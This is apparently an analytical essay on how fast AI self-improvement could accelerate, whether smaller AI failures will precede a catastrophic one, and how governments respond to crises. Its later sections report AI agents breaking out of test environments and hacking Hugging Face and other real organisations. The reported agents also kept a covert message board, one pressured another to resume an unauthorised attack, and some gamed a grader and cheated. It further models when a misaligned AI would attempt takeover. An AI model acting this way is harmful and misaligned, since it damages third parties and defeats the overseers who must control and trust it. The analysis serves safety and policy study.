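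He thinks it more plausible that progress will start at the pace human researchers can manage and accelerate as AI takes over more of the work. It would then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the rounds are as short as they can get, and eventually level off. The simple formula could be a good guide during the accelerating phase, even though its end point is wrong.

This is only slightly reassuring for governments. Ord stresses that a tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. He also warns that short-term measurements can't show whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on returns at levels of capability nobody has reached yet. Regulators who wait for proof of an explosion therefore might not get it in time to act.

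### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Davidson and Eth. Among the others are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who have warned about its dangers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The paper is harder to dismiss as the view of outsiders because people from leading developers helped write it, although those companies also benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful.

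Much of Chan and colleagues' evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from AI developers. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's R&D work that AI did largely by itself, with only general human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In 2023, AI systems could do research tasks that took an expert seconds, and the best can now do tasks that take an expert hours or days. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do.

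They then estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that systems with expert research ability would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, which have not reached that level.

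Whether those researchers would accelerate progress depends on r. Chan and colleagues take their figures from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

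To turn these estimates into a date, they use a more general formula, r = λ/β, which matches the simpler one when λ is 1. λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the current rate would then take about five weeks.

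The value of λ looks high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve each month. Ord, following the economist Charles Jones, takes λ to be at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the ratio of the two averages, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. That is still soon, but the extra six months or so is longer than governments took to agree on the notification treaty after Chernobyl.

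Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The historical data come from years when developers were also adding chips very quickly, and some of the progress credited to better software may have been possible only because of those chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, a crude proxy. Economists have tested equations of this type on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

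They also consider what else could slow the process. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and internet text is already growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. Overall, they judge that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one.

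Their conclusion about institutions is much firmer. They write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards may take years to set up and "would come too late if preparations began only after such capabilities had already arrived". That sentence is about defences against misuse and seizures of power, but they apply the same reasoning to regulating AI research, where they say governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges.

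This leaves some room for learning. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare texts in advance, but they expect a crisis to bring those texts into force. Under the approach of Chan and colleagues, a measurement could do so instead, such as a sharp rise in the share of research that AI performs. Governments would need to see these measurements, and most of the relevant data exist only inside the companies, so required reporting is among the first steps Chan and colleagues propose.

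### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to measure whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and Chan and colleagues agree that a software-driven explosion would require it.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

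The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

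This is the best evidence that no intelligence explosion had begun by then, but it is sensitive to r. They assumed a return to research of 1 because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms had both roughly tripled each year. If the return were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, slightly below the 9% estimate. This comparison is rough because the two papers define research effort slightly differently, but it shows that the gap between today's AI and the threshold could result from one uncertain assumption.

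The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the true figure is rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though it might be brief. AI is likely to help more with some parts of the work than with others, and the parts it helps least would then limit the overall pace. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however capable the system that rewrites it. AI might also improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly elsewhere.

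Governments might not notice when AI self-improvement starts to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of this feedback loop with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds. An epidemic can pass that threshold while there are still few cases, and AI research could likewise pass it before any acceleration is visible. Progress may also be rapid below the threshold, just because companies are spending more.

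A direct test of AI agents as researchers gave much less impressive results than the developers' own figures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results.

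The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Each agent gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They tested ideas on small datasets, many of them synthetic, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

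Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the experiment is relevant to the formula's assumption that AI can fully replace human researchers. If agents can write code but cannot tell which questions are worth pursuing, people will still limit the pace of research, and adding millions of agents would help much less than the workforce estimate suggests. Developers have released stronger models since, so the finding may not hold for long.

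### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, including through regulation. Sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least eight raised both the fear and the doubts.

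Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject, so their views may not represent the whole field.

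Of the 20 people who clearly said what they expected companies to do with AI systems that could do AI research, half thought companies would keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If they do, an international body that learned about AI from products on the market would be studying systems that the companies had already surpassed internally.

Forecasts also vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey about effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good prediction record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might not triple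 the rate of progress if a lack of chips or diminishing returns held it back.

### The time that experiments need

Even a very capable AI would have to test its ideas, and some tests take a long time no matter how intelligent the tester is. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, uses the need for slow tests to argue that a superintelligence would not quickly transform the physical world. He describes an explosion in slow motion, in which many important experimental breakthroughs take months or years.

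Luuk illustrates the argument with a computer simulation in which agents of varying intelligence search for useful discoveries. An agent's intelligence affects which idea it tests next but not how long the test takes. An agent that deliberately picks the best idea 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. A perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish in a simulated physical field and 9.4 in a digital one, but Luuk had set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulation therefore mostly shows what follows from his assumption and is not evidence about how long real experiments would take.

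He accepts that the argument also has an exception in purely digital fields, where tests can run at the speed of computers. Much of AI research is digital, so slow experiments might delay new drugs, materials or weapons without stopping AI from improving its own software. They would also give little protection against attacks on computer networks. Physical delays can even favour an attacker. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

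### Comparing the clocks

Developers and forecasters often track progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, an American research organisation, defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, this length at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They say that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects in mid-2028.

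A doubling time of four months lies between those two rates. At that pace, the five months that governments took to respond to Chernobyl would allow 1.25 doublings, making the tasks AI can complete about 2.4 times as long. The six years between the discoveries in Iraq and the Model Additional Protocol would allow 18 doublings, making them about 262,000 times as long. The next table shows how many times software capability would double during these delays, and during the 28 months between the report of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, under different values of r. It counts from when AI takes over the research and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

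| Length of the response | Steady pace (r = 1) | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Chernobyl) | 1.25 doublings | 1.3 doublings | 1.3 doublings |
| 28 months (ozone) | 7 doublings | 12.5 doublings | Beyond the formula's limit |
| 72 months (Iraq) | 18 doublings | Beyond the formula's limit | Beyond the formula's limit |

The six-year response looks far too slow even without an intelligence explosion, because after 18 doublings at a steady pace, inspectors would have rules written for completely different systems. With a response within five months, the systems would still be similar in every column, as long as the warning comes early. But if r is 2 and the warning comes eight months after AI takes over the research, the same five months contain about six doublings.

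Neither these doublings nor task length measures danger. Ord compares METR's measure to the time a machine runs before it breaks down. The measure could rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in the tests, but the system might still be poor at learning new things or at original thought. The tests include nothing that takes a person more than 16 hours, and METR says it cannot use them to estimate longer task lengths. Extrapolating eighteen doublings from 16 hours means little, because the result is a task that would take one person about two thousand working years.

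Danger also depends on things that tests of task length don't measure, such as what a system is trying to do, what it has access to and how well people have defended the things it could attack. Luuk argues that control over important infrastructure matters more than intelligence, and a mediocre system in charge of a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that can only answer questions. A hundredfold increase in task length might therefore add very little danger if people restricted what AI systems could do, while a single doubling might add a great deal if it enabled a system to evade the people monitoring it.

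## Would smaller disasters come before an unrecoverable one?

How long governments have to respond depends on when the first clear warning comes, and some writers on AI risk doubt that one will come. Yudkowsky, the best known of them, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everybody. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, shares many of their fears, but he expects weaker systems to fail visibly first and people to learn from those failures.

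### The case against a clear warning

In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe". They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that let people shut it down at the last moment. A disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a deadly pathogen, AI companies might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics.

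They also doubt that harm will grow in proportion to ability. For example, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI systems may never go through a stage where their behavior is unmistakably alarming but they are still too weak to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky had explained part of this reasoning in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that before any AI can hide all of its actions from its operators, there will be one that can hide only 95% of them. But he argued that this AI would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect the operators to notice. An even weaker system might learn to avoid some of the things its operators object to, and they would probably mistake this for good behaviour. He also pointed out that an attack in which four large planes are crashed need not be preceded by one in which a small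 plane is crashed into a building. There was a smaller attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, a bomb that killed six people, but the American response was far smaller than the response to September 11. This fits his further point that reactions can grow suddenly even when events build up gradually.

Small warnings might even make a later response less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. After the technology improves, the same alarm is hard to raise again because everyone has learned not to take it seriously. They think this has already happened with AI systems that lied to researchers or tried to escape in contrived laboratory tests.

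If the Lemoine effect is real, it is also a problem for people who raise loud alarms early, as Yudkowsky and Soares have done for years. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes a related dispute among people worried about AI. Some think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and officials willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public might respond better to a blunt message.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and the world was paying attention to little else. Yet in August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction. A shock can also lead to drastic action that has little to do with its cause, as when the United States invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some American officials had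 already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government. They conclude that people who want a ban on superintelligence must prepare for a crisis in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues give the same advice for more modest agreements.

### The case for visible failures first

Christiano set out the opposing view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky was responding to in 2021. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be hard to miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three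 chance.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to look normal until the world suddenly ended. He argued that regulation and bureaucracy would keep moderately capable AI from changing the economy much. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI for it, so weaker but useful versions should appear first.

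Christiano returned to the subject in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers have to get the first critical try right, but argued that they can learn something about it beforehand by creating and studying small versions of the failures they fear, including AI that behaves well only to deceive its programmers. He also doubted that AI could keep its abilities secret for long, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. By the time AI can design advanced nanotechnology, people will have seen earlier systems do things that were only slightly less impressive. Those earlier systems could also speed up safety research.

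The argument from training is stronger for abilities than for intentions. A system could earn high scores by showing everything it can do without giving any sign of what it would do if nobody could stop it.

Christiano was much more hopeful about science than about institutions. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there may be no "fire alarm", and that most experts may not accept the danger until AI already poses a substantial risk to humanity's survival every year. Companies can probably build valuable products without making AI reliably safe, so their failures won't force them to solve the problem. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder". In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at 50%, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. Supporters of incremental strengthening can therefore cite Christiano for the premise that smaller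 failures will come first, but not that governments will respond well.

### Willingness and ability

Much of the dispute is about whether AI systems will become willing to act against people before they are able to win. As an illustration, suppose an AI system has aims that conflict with people's. Let p be its chance of achieving those aims if it acts now, and let w be its chance if it waits. If it acts and fails, people shut it down and it achieves nothing. A system that chooses whichever option is more likely to succeed will act now only if p is greater than w.

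If an AI system's abilities improve smoothly, it will act when its chance of success, p, has only just passed the lowest chance it will accept, w, so its first attempt will fail with a probability of about 1 − w. A patient system that expects to become much stronger might have a w of 0.95, and people would get a failed attempt to learn from only one time in twenty. If developers are about to replace the system with one that has different aims, w might be 0.2, and the first attempt would fail four times out of five. A sudden jump in ability would make a failed attempt less likely in both cases, because p might already be far above w when the system first had an opportunity to act.

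Yudkowsky's argument holds only if w is high for every system that might act. This is more plausible if most of the world's AI runs on copies of a few similar models. If there are many systems with different aims and prospects, the least patient will act first and will probably fail. People might also be warned by something much smaller than a failed attempt to take over the world, such as discovering that an AI system had successfully deceived a company's managers.

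The calculation covers only systems that plan ahead and care about failing. A system that does not consider the consequences of getting caught may act even when it has almost no chance of success, and it will give plenty of warnings. But people may learn little from those warnings about its more careful successors.

The dispute is also about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as its intelligence gradually increases, so that it never makes a drastic leap from weak to strong without further correction. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers do not understand their systems well enough to learn from failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires, a leaky cooling line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Yudkowsky and Soares argue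 that when an AI misbehaves, its developer usually just retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare.

Retraining may remove an AI system's tendency to misbehave, or it may teach the system which misbehaviour people notice, and the two results can look alike from outside. If the second happens often, each apparently successful repair would make the next warning harder to see. Christiano's proposal to study deception in weak systems is a reasonable response, though it depends on researchers being able to tell the two results apart.

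The debate over the book did not settle whether smaller disasters would come first. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three explicit premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. Even if all three are true, smaller disasters could still come first, and they might persuade people not to build a superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers little empirical evidence, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds its case unproven. Direct evidence about systems that behave well until they can win would be hard to get, but that difficulty does not make the theory more likely to be true.

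### Attacks that people directed

Incidents made public since November 2025 provide some evidence, beginning with cases in which people used AI to attack others. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude Code tool, which *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases, taking private data. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations during a ten-day investigation, but it did not tell the public until 13 November, about two months after it noticed the activity.

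According to Anthropic, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports doubts about how autonomous the operation was. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. People chose the targets, so the campaign is evidence about misuse, not about whether AI would act against human wishes.

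A more harmful attack got much less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Cybersecurity companies detected the attack and published the details. One of them, Dragos, reported in May that Claude had also identified the systems controlling a water utility's physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attacker had not previously planned to target them.

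Digital Spirits, a newsletter on AI policy, lists other signals that few people noticed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported, deep in a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment, as a simulated user had told it to, and then posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described what it believed was the first extortion attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and almost nobody outside the industry noticed.

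### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) says they were looking for the answers to a test and went to "extreme lengths" to get them.

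The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

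Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained control of part of the company's cloud systems. No source reports any deaths or injuries.

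OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the public disclosure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, eight weeks before that disclosure. An internal team noticed such access in late May, along with an improvised message board where agents meant to be isolated were leaving each other notes. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

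In early July the message board's traffic crashed the server that hosted it. OpenAI's first fix repaired the server but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. The security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and allowed the tests to resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July agents had built another one, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

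### What the other companies found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own tests, starting on 23 July. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest breach. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to Chan Ho-him's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

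Lowenstein, an American law firm, notes that Anthropic found only six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Developers run so many tests that even very rare behaviour can affect a real company. Lowenstein also cautions that two companies' disclosures do not establish a pattern across the industry. A third company, Meta, disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing.

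These discoveries give Christiano some support, because one disclosure led a competitor to find in a day accidents it had missed for months. They also support creating a body that collects incident reports, since Anthropic could have searched its records in May if it had known what to look for.

### Ordinary engineering failures?

Many security specialists thought the Hugging Face intrusion was easy to explain. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick quotes him approvingly in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She argues that OpenAI disabled safeguards, set up its test environment badly and exposed another company to harm, then described its negligence as proof of how powerful its models were. She fears that this description will lead lawmakers to focus on switches for shutting down rogue AI, when they should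 require incident reports and outside audits and make companies pay for the harm they cause. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warning signs that OpenAI missed.

OpenAI's full account, published after Klonick wrote, supports her on several points but makes the behaviour harder to explain by bad security alone. Records from one training run show agents probing the limits of their environment increasingly often, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, then carried on. One judged the attack unauthorised and stopped, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (whether AI systems pursue what people intend) as of security.

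Bad security explains why the agents could get out, and training helps to explain why they tried. Both are engineering failures in a broad sense, but that doesn't make them poor warnings, since bad reactor design and broken rules also contributed to Chernobyl. Engineers know how to build better barriers around a test, but nobody has shown how to train a highly capable system so that it reliably stops when a task is impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

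### From these systems to stronger ones

The incidents show that some AI systems will break rules and damage other people's property long before they could defeat humanity. That contradicts anyone who expected no visible misbehaviour before a takeover, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who predicted signs that people would find ambiguous. Readers of the Hugging Face story did disagree about it within days. Some admired the models' skill, some demanded a ban on superintelligence, and others blamed sloppy work. Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, which resembles the reaction Yudkowsky and Soares had imagined after a pathogen attack. He had some reason to think so, because commercial models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack.

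The Lemoine effect held up less well. The July intrusion drew bipartisan attention in Washington, even though nine months of neglected signals should have made it seem like old news. Digital Spirits suggests that it made a better story than the earlier cases, and that people listened because the AI companies themselves said it was important. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and so did Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Familiarity can make people less alarmed, but a vivid enough case can apparently alarm them again. The Mexican attack harmed far more people and had much less effect, so the incidents that get attention may not be the most serious ones.

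Covino and colleagues add that the intrusion probably fell below the thresholds at which American state laws require a report. The public learned as much as it did because the companies chose to publish. Fortune reported on 26 August 2026 that OpenAI had asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore left out the signs that OpenAI's staff had missed in May and June.

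None of these cases tests Yudkowsky's central claim, which concerns a system that understands what it would lose by being caught and waits. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a high test score. An employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune in July 2026 that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", though it behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents seem to have acted without weighing w in the earlier calculation. Tests of ability don't test the claim either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, increasingly able to carry out long cyberattacks, but tests of what a model can do on request are a poor guide to how it will act unasked.

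One detail does resemble the behaviour Yudkowsky worries about. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program also checked whether they had used the intended method. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, but the agents were already adjusting their behaviour to what they thought the scoring program would see.

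Investigators know this because the agents wrote down their reasoning in ordinary language and OpenAI kept the records. Anthropic found its three breaches in old transcripts. Both discoveries depended on readable records, and a stronger system that knew people would read its notes might write misleading ones. Investigators would then find nothing wrong in the notes, whether the system was safe or waiting for a better opportunity.

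## Have AI incidents so far produced stronger institutions?

Governments have let many serious accidents pass without agreeing on anything. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared several past crises and found five conditions that seemed to make international agreement more likely. The first three were an existing body with technical expertise and enough standing to bring hostile governments together, a clear cause, and harm that crossed borders, which gave several countries a stake in preventing a repeat. The other two were government interests close enough to outweigh rivalries, and solutions that somebody had already prepared.

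Chernobyl met all five conditions. Scientists could trace the fallout to one reactor, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so it did not have to trust a conference called by Western governments. The ozone hole also met all five, partly through commercial luck. The chemical industry had resisted limits on CFCs for ten years, but by the mid-1980s DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell and came to support regulation. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues also emphasise existing mandates and prepared texts.

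The five conditions come from a few famous cases, which The Option Space chose partly because people who write about AI often cite them. The conditions also overlap, and once governments have agreed, it is easy to conclude that their interests were aligned. The newsletter offers the conditions as a rough guide, and they probably work better as a checklist than as a forecast.

### Crises that produced little binding law

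On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The accident greatly changed American nuclear power. The federal regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their safety records.

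France and the Netherlands sent observers and many governments reviewed their own rules, but there was no push for a treaty. The radiation had not reached other countries, and the accident revealed faults that the US government could correct by itself. In 1982, the IAEA began sending teams to review power plant safety, but only where the host government invited them.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale, yet The Option Space notes that it produced only a non-binding action plan. The IAEA was by then much stronger than in 1986, and it was clear that a tsunami had caused the accident by cutting off the power that cooled the reactors. Switzerland also proposed a solution, an amendment to the 1994 treaty on nuclear safety that would have required governments to bring old reactors closer to the standards for new ones. In 2015 the treaty's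 members failed to agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Much of the fallout had drifted over the Pacific, so few neighbouring countries suffered, while every country with old reactors would have had to pay for the upgrades.

COVID-19 did far more harm than any reactor accident and affected every country, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed to deal with it. In December 2021, about two years after the outbreak began, WHO members agreed to create a pandemic treaty. They then took more than three years to negotiate it. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is the first legally binding global treaty on preparing for pandemics, so the crisis did eventually produce some law. But nobody can directly enforce the treaty, the United States has not joined, and governments left questions about sharing dangerous pathogens unresolved.

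Governments did even less about laboratory safety. They never agreed whether the COVID-19 virus had spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory, and the dispute became part of the rivalry between the United States and China. People who proposed strict international rules for laboratories therefore couldn't cite the pandemic as an agreed example of a laboratory accident. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but it produced a weaker and much slower agreement than Chernobyl did. Even a very severe disaster may not lead to strong agreements when its cause is unclear and governments are hostile to each other.

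### Companies and national governments

The quickest responses to the Hugging Face intrusion came from people who could act without anyone else's consent. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models so that it could work on making them safer and more secure, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The company made this decision itself and could reverse it. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as an argument for common standards, which would keep a cautious developer from falling behind.

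The most developed plan for such standards predates the intrusion. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how the body would work. AI companies would fund it, and a board with a majority of independent experts would oversee tests for dangerous abilities, including hacking, biology and deception. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States.

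Hassabis had spent months briefing governments and other companies before he published his plan, so it can't have been a response to the July attack. But the attack probably helped the plan, as Kingdon's theory would predict for a solution that already existed. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month it was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

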